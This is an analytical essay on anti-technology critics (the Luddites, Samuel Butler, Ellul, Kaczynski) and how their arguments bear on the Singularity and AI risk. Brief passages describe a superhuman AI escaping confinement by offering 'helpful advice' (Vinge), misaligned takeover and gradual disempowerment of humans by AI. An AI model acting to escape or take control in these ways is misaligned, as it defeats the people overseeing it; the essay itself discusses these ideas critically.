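# Anti-technology critiques and the AI risk debate: Kaczynski, religious and environmental opponents of the Singularity

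## The Singularity and the older fear of machines that escape control

Anti-technology critics argue that advanced technology, as a whole or in its most powerful forms, does people more harm than good. They agree on little else. Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and lay theologian, thought that the pursuit of efficiency had come to govern every human activity. Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995, wrote a manifesto calling for the end of industrial society. Religious critics object that people who try to make life or minds take a role that belongs to God, and environmental critics argue that industry exceeds what the living world can sustain. A more recent group, most of whom like technology and many of whom build it, warn that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and end humanity.

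Much of the argument between these camps is about the Singularity, a predicted point when machines more intelligent than humans drive change faster than humans can foresee or direct.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The central argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and its successor a better one again, until human intelligence was far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". Given his definition, it is hard to deny that the first machine could design a better one. But if each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, progress could become very slow even with increasingly clever designers.

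Good opened his abstract with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. He expected it to be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The mathematician Alan Turing had already remarked in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this remark near the start of a timeline of such ideas.

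Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did the most to attach the word "Singularity" to Good's intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the date largely on steady improvements in computer hardware. He thought this intelligence might come from artificial intelligence, but also that large computer networks might "wake up", people might become so closely linked to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself.

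Vinge based his expectation of a rupture on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would surpass humans roughly as far as humans surpass animals, and at that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded". He listed physical extinction among the possible outcomes and suggested that it might not be the most frightening one, given the many ways in which humans treat animals. He thought that laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first. He also thought that no one could keep such a machine confined for long, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also set it free.

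Vinge also reasoned that his prediction would fail if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. In that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever wake up.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil says that the curves have not flattened. He told Science Friday that improvement in computing has followed a straight line on a logarithmic graph for 81 years, through relays, transistors and integrated circuits. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004) explains this as a feedback loop in which each stage of evolution uses the more capable methods of the last stage to create the next. The rate of progress therefore rises exponentially, first in living things and then in the technology they make. On this basis, Kurzweil expects an AI that can match any person at any task by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, when people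 who have merged with their machines will be, in effect, a billion times more intelligent (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025).

Kurzweil's straight line measures computing hardware, so predicting a machine mind from it requires a further argument. Vinge expected the software to involve "lots of false starts". The word "singularity" also doesn't fit an exponential curve. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity, but an exponential curve is finite at every date, however steep it gets. Reaching infinity at a definite date requires faster growth, for example at a rate proportional to the square of the present level instead of to the level itself. The year 2045 is therefore when Kurzweil's curve reaches a certain level, and nothing in the curve's shape distinguishes that year from others.

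Later writers settled on names for what Good, Vinge and Kurzweil described. A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Good gave an early statement of this problem in his 1959 advice, but no method for solving it. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of this definition covers a future where people survive only as animals now survive among humans. *Transhumanism* is the view that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The merger with machines that Kurzweil hopes for is a transhumanist idea, and he has answered its critics at length.

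### The Luddites and Samuel Butler

Critics of these technologies are soon called Luddites, but the original Luddites had a more specific grievance than the hatred of machines that the name suggests. Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against* dates the beginning of the movement to 11 March 1811, when troops in Nottingham broke up a crowd demanding more work and better wages. That night workers smashed textile machinery in a nearby village. The attacks spread across some 70 miles of England in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd, and the last came in 1816. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence. The historian Eric Hobsbawm counted 12,000 troops deployed against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to the Peninsula in 1808.

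The Luddites often broke stocking frames, a familiar type of knitting machine invented more than two hundred years earlier. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argued that frame-breaking in the East Midlands was a way of bargaining, an explanation that has largely held up. Most hosiery firms rented frames to knitters scattered through the villages, where a strike was hard to organize and harder to enforce. Breaking a frame stopped the work and cost the employer money. English workers had used machine-breaking this way for a century before Ludd, and in the coalfields and the cloth trade it had sometimes won them higher wages or something like a contract.

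Some Luddites did object to particular machines. Smithsonian magazine quotes Kevin Binfield, who edited a collection of the Luddites' writings, as saying that they "were totally fine with machines", but that fits the Midland knitters better than it fits everyone who took the name. Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* says that Luddites also opposed new devices that threatened their crafts, such as shearing frames and mechanical looms. Hobsbawm too describes the shearmen, who finished woollen cloth, as fighting particular machines. Even these objections were selective. In Lancashire, a generation before the Luddites, rioters spared spinning-jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories. These workers were defending a wage and some control over their own work. The journalist Brian Merchant, in National Geographic's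 *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, also says that factory work would leave them "subservient to bosses", but none of them expected the machines themselves to take charge.

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, described machines overtaking humans in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he wrote to a Christchurch newspaper on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. He applied Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery. He suggested that all machines descend from the lever, and that human use does for them what natural selection does for animals, since people keep and improve whatever serves them. He argued that machines were changing far faster than any living thing, and that people were daily giving them more of the self-regulating power that would one day be to them "what intellect has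 been to the human race". Eventually, he predicted, humans would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to humans.

In his letter, Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and above all build more of them. The machine in Good's argument can design its successors, so it already does part of the work that Butler thought would require humans. If it can also build them, Butler's reason for expecting kindness no longer holds.

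The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. Butler wrote that any objection that this was impossible would only prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This argument is too convenient, since it treats an objection as evidence. But later critics took seriously the idea behind it, that people can become unable to give up machines long before the machines are intelligent.

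Butler returned to the subject in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in a country that has done away with its advanced machinery. An unnamed local writer makes the case for doing so in a treatise called *The Book of the Machines*. He fears the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines "are becoming something very different", rather than any existing machine, and he wants to check this movement while people still can. He tells those who trust in human moral influence that it will never be safe to rely on a machine's moral sense. He expects nobody to resist, because most people accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing at a lower price, and because the change will be so gradual that "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly", without a clash between humans and machines.

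Butler did not believe any of this. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the machine theory "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it "for mere fun", to show how easily an ingenious writer can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*, an eighteenth-century defence of Christianity, and he was dismayed that some reviewers thought he was laughing at Darwin. The first detailed account of machines that come to rule was therefore a parody of bad reasoning by analogy. This is a good reason to be wary of arguments of this type, but it does not refute them, since Good reached a similar conclusion without relying on a likeness between machines and animals.

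### Three complaints

The Luddites, Butler's fictional author and Vinge worried about different things, and critics of technology often switch between these worries without saying so.

One complaint is that technology takes away people's power to direct their own lives. Butler's humans are the purest example, because they are well fed and kindly treated but no longer decide anything. Another complaint is that some technologies violate a natural or divine order. On this view, humans should not make or remake certain things, and a project may be wrong even if everyone who lives with the result is safe and free. A third complaint, the fear that technology will destroy us, is mainly a prediction and should be judged by the evidence about what machines will do.

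If engineers built a superintelligence that reliably did what people intended, the fear of a machine takeover would lose most of its force. Someone who objects to creating minds at all, however, would have no reason to drop the objection, and someone who cares about autonomy might worry more, because people hand over more decisions to a machine they can trust.

The table lists the critics and their complaints. One of them, Bill Joy, a computer scientist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, urged researchers in 2000 to abandon some lines of work.

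| Complaint | Chiefly made by | Also made by |
|---|---|---|
| Technology takes away autonomy | Ellul; Kaczynski in his manifesto | The Luddites, about their own trades; the fictional author in *Erewhon*; AI researchers who expect people to lose influence step by step |
| Technology violates a natural or divine order | Religious critics; environmental critics who value nature for its own sake | Kaczynski, who holds up wild nature as the alternative to industry |
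| Technology may destroy us | AI researchers who fear a takeover by a machine with unintended goals; Joy | Vinge; environmental critics who fear ecological collapse; Kaczynski in his later work |

Kaczynski is in every row, which helps to explain why readers find it easy to link almost any critic of technology with him.

Of the forecasts behind the third complaint, Good's has already failed. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. As of October 2026, Vinge's range has about four years left, and Kurzweil's date for an AI that can do whatever a human can is about three years away. When Science Friday asked Kurzweil about 2029, which is also his date for a machine that can pass as human in conversation, he kept to it but said that most people now expected the event sooner.

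## Ellul, Kaczynski and the argument that technology removes human autonomy

The argument that technology takes away people's power to direct their own lives does not depend on artificial intelligence. Jacques Ellul made it at length in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, when computers were rare and did little more than calculate. Kaczynski read Ellul and kept much of his account of how technology grows, but drew a conclusion from it that Ellul did not.

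### Ellul on technique

Ellul wrote about *technique*, which he defined as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" at a given stage of development, in any human activity. Machines are only one kind of technique. Others include propaganda campaigns, athletes' training schedules and police filing systems. Ellul thought that technique had begun with the machine and had since become almost independent of it.

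People have always had methods, such as a woodcutter's way of swinging his axe. According to Ellul, for most of history custom, religion and taste determined which methods people used and how far they cared to improve them. He thought the modern world differed because people in every field now deliberately compare methods and look for the single most efficient one.

This comparison makes technique grow by its own logic. Ellul thought that once someone has measured two methods and found one more efficient, there is nothing left to choose, just as no one chooses whether four is larger than three. A manager or general who keeps the less efficient method loses to a rival who doesn't. Improvements also build on one another. Thousands of people make small ones without a common plan, and a discovery in one field supplies tools to several others. Ellul therefore expected techniques to multiply geometrically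 and their growth to be irreversible within a given civilization.

Techniques also create problems that only further techniques can solve, as in Ellul's example from the textile trade. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny relieved the shortage but then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, which gave Edmund Cartwright a reason to build a power loom. Nobody involved set out to mechanize the whole industry.

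Ellul also argued that people cannot keep the good techniques and discard the bad, because they form a whole. A police force that wants to be sure of catching criminals has to watch everyone, however decent its aims. He therefore called technique autonomous, meaning that it follows its own standard, efficiency, regardless of the politics or morals of the people who apply it. On this view, socialist and capitalist states end up running their factories in much the same way.

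Ellul did not think the outcome was inevitable. In his foreword to the American edition, he wrote that he was describing the probable course of events, and that his forecast would fail if enough people understood the threat and tried to change course. But he offered no programme for doing this, and he doubted that many people would want one. *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society* (Fulano, 1996) reprinted a passage in which Ellul argued that people had transferred their sense of the sacred to technique itself.

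The weakest step in the argument is the claim that measurement leaves people nothing to choose. Efficiency is the ratio of results to resources used, so somebody has to decide which results and resources to count. A furnace that uses less fuel may need more labour. Either of two methods can be the more efficient one, depending on whose resources are counted.

### The objection that people shape their technologies

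Many historians and sociologists of technology reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. They use case studies to argue that social choices shape technologies. In one of the best known, published in Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman's collection *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explains why refrigerators hum. Early in the twentieth century, American manufacturers had two workable designs, one with an electric compressor and one with a gas flame. The gas design had almost no moving parts, so it ran silently and had little to break. But General Electric and other large firms had the money to develop the compressor and an interest in selling electricity, while the makers of gas refrigerators were small and short of capital. The compressor won, and Cowan saw no reason to think it won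 because it was the better machine.

David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) is more directly about autonomy. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways of automating machine tools. In record-playback, the machine recorded a skilled machinist's movements and repeated them. In numerical control, programmers wrote the instructions in an office. The United States Air Force paid for the development of numerical control, and managers liked it partly because it took control of the work away from machinists. Noble argued that these interests, more than efficiency, led industry to choose numerical control.

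Some anarchists came to a similar view through politics. Loeb's *Potential, Power and Enduring Problems* (2015) traces it through Peter Kropotkin, Rudolf Rocker and Murray Bookchin, who saw every technology as part of a set of power relations, though they did not deny that technology could provide "plenty for all". On this view, someone who blames technology for a loss of freedom overlooks the people who own the technology.

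A defender of Ellul can answer that the refrigerator makers were fighting over which refrigerator Americans would buy. Both sides used engineers, accountants and salesmen, and neither proposed that people do without refrigeration. Ellul's claim was about the whole body of methods, which can grow steadily whichever design wins. This is a good reply, although it gives up the idea that each step has only one best method.

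The defender could also say that General Electric's capital and marketing were techniques too, so the more efficient organization did win. But if whatever wins counts as efficient, we learn nothing from the claim that efficiency always wins.

Noble's case is evidence both for and against Ellul's argument. The winning design extended an organization's control over its workers, as Ellul would have predicted, but identifiable people chose it for their own reasons when another design was available.

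The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power networks, took a position between the two camps that fits these cases better than either. He argued that technological systems gain momentum. People can choose how a young system develops, but it becomes much harder to redirect as it acquires capital, trained staff, customers and regulations. Later generations can then be bound by a system that an earlier one chose quite freely. Hughes's account is consistent with Ellul's observation that large systems resist control, but it attributes the resistance to causes that people can sometimes remove.

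### Kaczynski and his sources

Kaczynski resigned as an assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley and moved to a cabin in the Montana woods. He mailed many of his bombs to scientists and people in technology businesses. In 1995, under the pen name FC, he sent *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* a 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and threatened to kill more people unless they printed it. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen recounts in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019) that the FBI recommended publication, hoping a reader would identify the author. The newspapers published it jointly that September, Kaczynski's relatives recognized his style of argument, and the police arrested him. He died in a federal prison in June 2023, apparently by suicide, as Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) reports.

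After Kaczynski's arrest, a defence psychiatrist provisionally diagnosed him with schizophrenia, while the prosecutors argued that he killed out of hatred and used ideology as a cover. Neither side treated his ideas as the cause of his crimes. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, Fleming (2024) tested both accounts against the journals, drafts and letters in two university archives. Kaczynski had sought help for depression, anxiety and insomnia, but Fleming found little evidence of delusions. In a 1971 journal entry, Kaczynski called his motive "simply personal revenge", but he also named the scientific and bureaucratic establishment as the target and said that he hated what was happening to freedom. Fleming concludes that the motive was both personal and ideological.

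In an earlier study (2021), Fleming had traced the manifesto's ideas to three main sources: Ellul, the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. Morris's *The Human Zoo* (1969) compares city dwellers to captive animals that don't need to struggle for survival and so invent substitutes for that struggle. Seligman studied learned helplessness, the passivity that animals and people show after they learn that nothing they do makes a difference. Readers had noticed similarities to other critics of industry, such as Lewis Mumford and Paul Goodman, but Kaczynski had read neither of them when he submitted the manifesto.

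Kaczynski did not get his main ideas from environmentalists either. Fleming found that he first heard of the radical group Earth First! in about 1987, almost a decade after his first bomb. He cared about wild nature, and warned the Wilderness Society in 1969 that recreation would bring wilderness under scientific management. But his objection to technology was mostly about human psychology. He valued wildness chiefly as freedom from organized society, and preferred abandoned land that loggers had ruined to a national park with rules.

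Ellul did not share Kaczynski's politics. Mosaic quotes the writer Stephen Hayward, who notes that the two corresponded but that Ellul never became an anti-technology radical. Kaczynski adopted Ellul's idea that technology forms a single, self-extending whole. He called it the technological system, made up of industry, machines and the organizations that run them. He added a theory of what people need and claimed that only the end of the system could restore what they needed.

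### The manifesto's argument

Kaczynski numbered his paragraphs, which makes it possible to set out the argument fairly exactly:

1. Most people need to set goals, work for them and attain at least some of them, with a degree of autonomy. He calls this the *power process* (33–44).
2. Industrial society satisfies physical needs in return for little more than obedience. People therefore take up substitute goals, or *surrogate activities*, which most of them find less satisfying (38–41, 59–64).
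3. Freedom means control, alone or in a small group, over the life-and-death matters of one's own existence. Nobody has it while a large organization holds power over them, however kindly (94).
4. Industrial production requires huge numbers of people to cooperate, so organizations must regulate behaviour and make most of the decisions that affect an individual's life (114–119).
5. A new technology often starts as an option and then changes society until people have to use it (127, 156).
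6. Reform cannot permanently protect freedom from this process (2, 99–113, 121–139).

He concludes that people can recover their freedom only if the industrial system comes to an end (140).

To show that power alone does not satisfy people, Kaczynski imagines a man who gets whatever he wishes for (34). The man enjoys himself at first, then becomes bored, and may end up clinically depressed. Kaczynski divides human drives into three groups: those that take almost no effort to satisfy, those that take serious effort, and those that a person cannot satisfy whatever they do (59). In his account, people satisfy the power process by succeeding at drives in the second group. He argues that little that matters remains in that group, because industry makes food and shelter easy to get, while safety from a nuclear accident or an economic crisis is beyond any individual's efforts.

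Kaczynski anticipates the reply that crowding or rapid change explains modern unhappiness. He writes that settlers on the nineteenth-century American frontier lived through rapid change that went deeper than most people experience now, but they made the change themselves and showed no comparable distress (55–57). This is his best attempt to separate loss of control from other causes, but he offers only an impression that the settlers were optimistic and no measurements of how they felt.

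His test for a surrogate activity is also unreliable. He asks whether a person would feel seriously deprived without a goal if he had to spend his time on varied and interesting work to stay alive (39). By this test, marine biology was a surrogate activity for the emperor Hirohito because he would not have missed it. But a woman who had married someone else might never have missed her actual husband, and that does not make her marriage artificial. The test identifies replaceable goals, which include many that people rightly care about. Kaczynski also gives archaeology and comparative linguistics as examples of research with no conceivable relation to human welfare (88). Moen points out that archaeology would help anyone who wanted to know how pre-industrial societies lived, and that linguistic evidence helped to convict Kaczynski.

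The claim about optional technologies is much stronger, and Kaczynski's main example is the car (127). A walker could once go where he liked at his own pace. The first cars did not restrict him, and anyone who bought one could travel farther and faster. As cars multiplied, governments had to introduce licences, traffic laws and compulsory insurance. Then cities spread out until most people no longer lived within walking distance of work or shops. People who would rather walk now need a car or a bus, and they have to stop at traffic lights even when they are on foot.

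A technology can leave everyone worse off even when every buyer chooses sensibly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a walker has 10 points of well-being when nobody drives and loses one point each time another tenth of the population takes up driving, while a driver always has 2 points more than a walker. Everyone has a reason to buy a car, but once everyone has one, each person has 2 points instead of 10. If the walker loses only a tenth of a point at each step, everyone ends up with 11. The old way of life disappears in both cases, but people are worse off only in the first. To show that a technology has done harm, Kaczynski needs evidence of how large the losses are, as well as evidence that nobody can opt out.

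Kaczynski applies the same reasoning to treatments for the mind (156). If a harmless drug relieved stress and most people took it, employers and institutions could increase the pressure on everyone. Anyone who refused it would then face the added pressure without the drug's help. Each person would have a good reason to take the drug, and no one would have to intend the result.

A rule that binds everyone at once can sometimes prevent this kind of trap, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that no such rule will last. Kaczynski compares freedom to a man whose stronger neighbour repeatedly demands some of his land and settles for half of what he asked for, until he has it all (125). He argues that laws change with politics while inventions remain available, and that defenders of freedom must win every contest (133). He adds that the system may eventually solve its environmental problems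 because its survival requires it, but that its survival does not require preserving freedom (139).

He also relies on general principles of history. In his view, a small change to a long-term trend soon fades, and a change large enough to last alters the whole society in ways that nobody can predict (100–103). He admits that the principle about small changes is "almost a tautology" (101), since a trend that gave way to small changes would not be a long-term trend. This leaves open whether the loss of freedom is such a trend. He says the American Revolution only pushed American society farther in the direction it was already going (109). A defender of the principle can explain away almost any successful reform in the same way.

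Kaczynski calls the principles "rules of thumb" with exceptions (110), yet near the start he says that the system cannot be reformed so that it stops depriving people of dignity and autonomy (2). Rules of thumb can support the view that reform is difficult and that its gains need constant defence, but they cannot establish that reform is impossible.

### What Kaczynski expected from artificial intelligence

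The short passage on artificial intelligence (171–178) became the best-known part of the manifesto among technologists after Kurzweil quoted it and Joy took it up. In it, Kaczynski supposes that the system survives its coming troubles. He expected its survival to be decided within 40 to 100 years (162), or between 2035 and 2095. He then asks what happens if computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can.

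Kaczynski considers the possibility that people will allow machines to make all their own decisions (173). He declines to guess how such machines would behave and says only that humanity would be at their mercy. He expects people to drift into dependence on the machines, rather than hand over power deliberately or lose it in a machine revolt. As society grows more complex, people would let machines make more decisions for them because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually people could no longer make the necessary decisions intelligently, and they would depend on the machines so completely that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

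AI researchers now use the term *gradual disempowerment* for scenarios of this type, in which humans lose influence step by step as institutions come to depend on AI instead of people. This differs from a *misaligned takeover*, in which an AI with unintended goals acts to seize control, because it can happen even if no AI has goals of its own. Butler's fictional author feared the same gradual bondage to machines, but he thought nobody would resist because machines provided comfort and cheap goods. Kaczynski gives a reason that would also move careful and responsible people, since a hospital that ignored a better diagnosis would harm its patients.

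However, people can depend on a technology without being controlled by it, as they depend on sewers and power stations to stay alive. Machines that make decisions have more influence than these do, but people who cannot make a decision themselves may still be able to judge its results and replace the machine if the results are bad. Kaczynski's conclusion follows only if people lose this ability too. That could happen if the results took decades to appear, or if people had only the machines' own reports to go by.

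Alternatively, humans might keep control of the machines (174). Kaczynski thinks ordinary people would control their own cars and computers, while a tiny elite controlled the large systems. This elite would no longer need anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate everybody else, and a milder one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. A kind elite would look after people's health, raise their children well and give everyone a hobby. It would also have to treat anyone who was dissatisfied, or engineer away people's need for the power process. Such people might be happy, he writes, but they would have the status of domestic animals.

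Kaczynski's argument about labour does not depend on his theory of human needs. The Luddites could bargain by breaking frames because a stopped frame cost the employer money, as a strike does. If machines did all the work, ordinary people would lose that leverage, and their welfare would depend on the goodwill of whoever ran the machines or on political rights that survived the change. Kaczynski assumes that such rights would not survive, but barely argues the point. He does show that solving alignment would not answer his complaint, because in his scenario of a kind elite, the machines do exactly what the elite intends.

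Kaczynski then considers the possibility that researchers fail to develop artificial intelligence (175). Machines would still take over the simpler tasks, leaving a surplus of workers with less ability or training. Those who kept their jobs would need ever more training and would have to be more reliable and conforming, in work so specialized that it had little connection to the rest of life. He also allows for combinations of these scenarios, such as a society where machines do all the important work and people keep busy by shining each other's shoes and driving each other in taxis (176).

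He says that other scenarios are possible, but that he can think of no plausible ones that are "any more palatable" (177). He considers it overwhelmingly probable that people will depend more on large organizations and that other people will have engineered many of their physical and mental traits. He expects that within a few centuries neither humans nor other important organisms will exist as we know them.

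### Moen's criticism

Moen thinks the argument goes wrong in its values, which Kaczynski never states or defends. Kaczynski judges harms from technology and harms from nature by different standards. He grants that "primitive man" was powerless against disease, but says that such a man could accept the risk stoically, as part of the nature of things (69). Moen asks why people in industrial societies could not be equally stoical about pollution or bureaucracy. Moen sees the same imbalance when Kaczynski worries about power stations failing and bureaucracies oppressing people, but not about rains failing or tribes oppressing people.

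An assessment that counts technology's harms in full and hardly counts its benefits will always come out against technology. Moen says that Kaczynski considers only the negative effects, and points to vaccines, antibiotics, clean water and an average life expectancy at birth that has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. His claim goes too far, since Kaczynski acknowledges in the manifesto's opening paragraph that people live longer, but Kaczynski gives this gain almost no weight. Evidence that people are happy could not change his verdict either, because he writes that he would oppose industrial society even if most people in it were well satisfied, since he finds it demeaning to live by surrogate activities (86).

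One of Moen's examples is less fair. He notes Kaczynski's concession that the law lets people live in the wild (73), and says that Kaczynski dismisses this option because society's permission destroys its value. Kaczynski makes that point about permission in a different discussion, about whether society could arrange for people to go through the power process (76). His actual objection to the option of living in the wild is that very little wild country remains.

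The difference in standards also has a better defence than the one Kaczynski gives. Many political philosophers think that being subject to another person's will is a special kind of wrong, different from harm by natural events such as storms. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as the absence of such domination, so even a kind master makes a person unfree. This definition is close to Kaczynski's own (94), and it can justify treating a regulator's power differently from a drought. But it does not make a child's death from infection less bad, and it applies equally to the power of chiefs, husbands and elders in societies without industry. Kaczynski mentions the abuse of women in some of those societies (45) but does not count it as a loss of freedom.

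Moen thinks two of Kaczynski's worries remain forceful without the double standard. The first is that people cannot foresee the effects of major technologies, as nobody knew that the printing press would set off the Reformation. The second is that groups that hold back from a useful technology lose ground to groups that don't, which makes it hard for anyone to wait until regulators are ready. Kaczynski later developed this point about competition into a separate argument. Moen observes that advocates of human enhancement, such as Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, share these worries and propose research, stronger institutions and international cooperation.

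Both worries also count against Kaczynski. The arrival of machines that surpass people at everything would be a very large change, so if nobody can predict the results of a large change, he has no basis for calling his forecasts overwhelmingly probable. He could reply that he is only extending an existing trend, but by his own principles, large changes break trends. Competition would also defeat his remedy, since any country that kept its industry would gain an advantage over those that gave it up.

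The claim that optional technologies become compulsory survives Moen's criticism, because it is about how choices interact, not whether the result is good. Kaczynski's claim that reform is impossible fails independently of that criticism, because his principles are too loose to support it. The power process plausibly describes one thing people need, but he gives little evidence that its frustration is the main cause of modern unhappiness. People could drift into dependence on machines whether or not he is right about values or history. They would only have to keep accepting machine decisions because those decisions are better, and eventually lose the ability to check them.

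## Kaczynski's later argument that competition makes technology destroy its makers

In the manifesto, Kaczynski thought the technological system might survive and even solve its environmental problems, but that people would lose their freedom. He had changed his mind by 2011, when he argued in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* that competition between powerful organizations would ruin the conditions that all complex life depends on. He expanded the essay into the second chapter of *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016; second edition 2020), a book he wrote in prison. Readers can assess this prediction even if they don't share his concern for the power process or wild nature.

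### Why he thought nobody can steer a society

The book opens with a chapter on plans that went wrong. Prohibition cut American drinking by sixty or seventy percent but created a huge business for criminal gangs. When Solon freed the serfs of Attica in the sixth century BC, the Athenians bought or captured slaves to replace them. Kaczynski blamed such results largely on complexity. He cited an estimate that calculating rational prices for the American economy would take 60 trillion simultaneous equations, without accounting for psychology or politics.

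He also appealed to chaos theory, using a simple calculation. It starts with a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself and then by 3.7, and repeats with the result. A tiny error in the starting number soon makes the prediction useless, and each extra decimal place of accuracy in that number allows only about six or seven more steps. Kaczynski thought a modern society must have some parts that behave like this. Better computers wouldn't help a society predict itself, because the computers belong to the society and make it more complex.

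Kaczynski considered the objection that people might be able to control a society without predicting its path. Nobody can predict the path of an empty car down a rough hillside, but a driver can steer around the worst bumps knowing only roughly what the next turn of the wheel will do. He answered that a society has no single driver. People disagree about where to go, and leaders have much less power than they appear to. President Truman complained that he spent most of his time persuading people to do what they should have done anyway. Even a wise dictator would need a long line of successors with the same values.

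These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could guide a whole society to a chosen destination over centuries, but avoiding one particular disaster requires much less. The last two chapters of *Anti-Tech Revolution* advise a movement on how to bring the system down. In a review of the book, John Jacobi objects that this plan contradicts the first chapter, which he finds irrefutable.

### Self-propagating systems

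Kaczynski defines a *self-propagating system* as anything that tends to promote its own survival and spread, either by growing in size or power or by producing new systems with some of its traits. Organisms, wolf packs, nations, corporations and political parties all qualify. Nobody has to intend the result. Wolves, for example, don't plan the future of their pack.

Kaczynski begins with the principle that systems with the traits best suited to survival tend to survive better than others. He admits that this is a tautology. He then adds seven propositions that he finds plausible but says he can't prove:

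1. In a rich enough environment, self-propagating systems arise, and natural selection gives them increasingly subtle ways to survive and spread.
2. In the short term, selection favours systems that take whatever advantage they can get now and largely ignore what it will cost them later.
3. Systems that form part of a larger system come to depend on it and on the conditions inside it.
4. Transport and communication limit the area over which a system can operate.
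5. Some human groups spread until they come close to that limit.
6. Because transport and communication are now worldwide, some groups will operate across the globe, and this would still be true if machines replaced people.
7. Power therefore ends up mostly with a small number of global systems.

Most of the argument depends on the second proposition. Kaczynski illustrates it with several small kingdoms that share a forest. A kingdom that clears more land can grow more food, support more people and raise a bigger army. A kingdom that saves its trees for the future becomes weaker, and its neighbours conquer it. Eventually only reckless kingdoms remain, the forest is gone, and they all collapse.

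When such contests were local, the damage was local too, and people elsewhere could carry on. Kaczynski thinks rapid worldwide transport and communication have removed this protection. Researchers who study industrial accidents have found that a system is most likely to fail catastrophically when it is both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a breakdown in one part spreads quickly to others. He argues that the whole world now fits this description. He expects a few global rivals using modern technology to alter the climate, the atmosphere and the oceans so drastically that only some of the simplest organisms, such as certain bacteria and algae, survive.

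Kaczynski doesn't think peace would last, whether one rival defeated all the others or they all agreed to it. In his view, the world would remain complex and tightly coupled. The winner's parts, which had cooperated against outside enemies, would turn on one another once those enemies were gone. New competitors would also keep evolving ways to escape notice or suppression, as drug cartels do now.

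The cells of an animal's body cooperate without an outside enemy. Kaczynski replies that this cooperation took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, during which countless lineages failed while others continued. Global systems would number in the dozens or perhaps hundreds, and the failure of any one could bring down the rest. That would leave too few trials for evolution to produce anything as orderly as a body.

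### How much restraint costs

The kingdoms example leaves out how quickly the careful kingdom falls behind. Suppose two rivals start at the same size. One grows by 20% a round, while the other grows more slowly because it restrains itself in some way, such as by sparing its forest or testing its products.

| Growth of the restrained rival | Its share of the total after 30 rounds | Rounds until its share falls below 1% |
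|---|---|---|
| 19.8% | 49% | 2,755 |
| 18% | 38% | 274 |
| 10% | 7% | 53 |

The restrained rival loses ground in every row, as Kaczynski predicts in his second proposition. But if it grows at 18%, it is still a major power after 30 rounds, with time to find allies or benefit from its competitor's mistakes. An accident that shrank the faster rival by 40% would erase the lead. If the restrained rival grows at only 10%, it is nearly irrelevant after 30 rounds.

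Kaczynski's argument also depends on who suffers from recklessness. In a footnote, he imagines two savings associations during a property boom. The reckless one offers higher interest and takes most of the other's depositors, then goes broke when the boom ends. If the cautious association is still in business, it has benefited from its caution. In the forest, caution never helps, because the collapse ruins everyone. His conclusion therefore requires that restraint put competitors at a serious disadvantage and that the damage be shared.

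If a rule instead requires both rivals to restrain themselves, both grow at 18%. Each ends up smaller than it could have been but keeps half of the total permanently.

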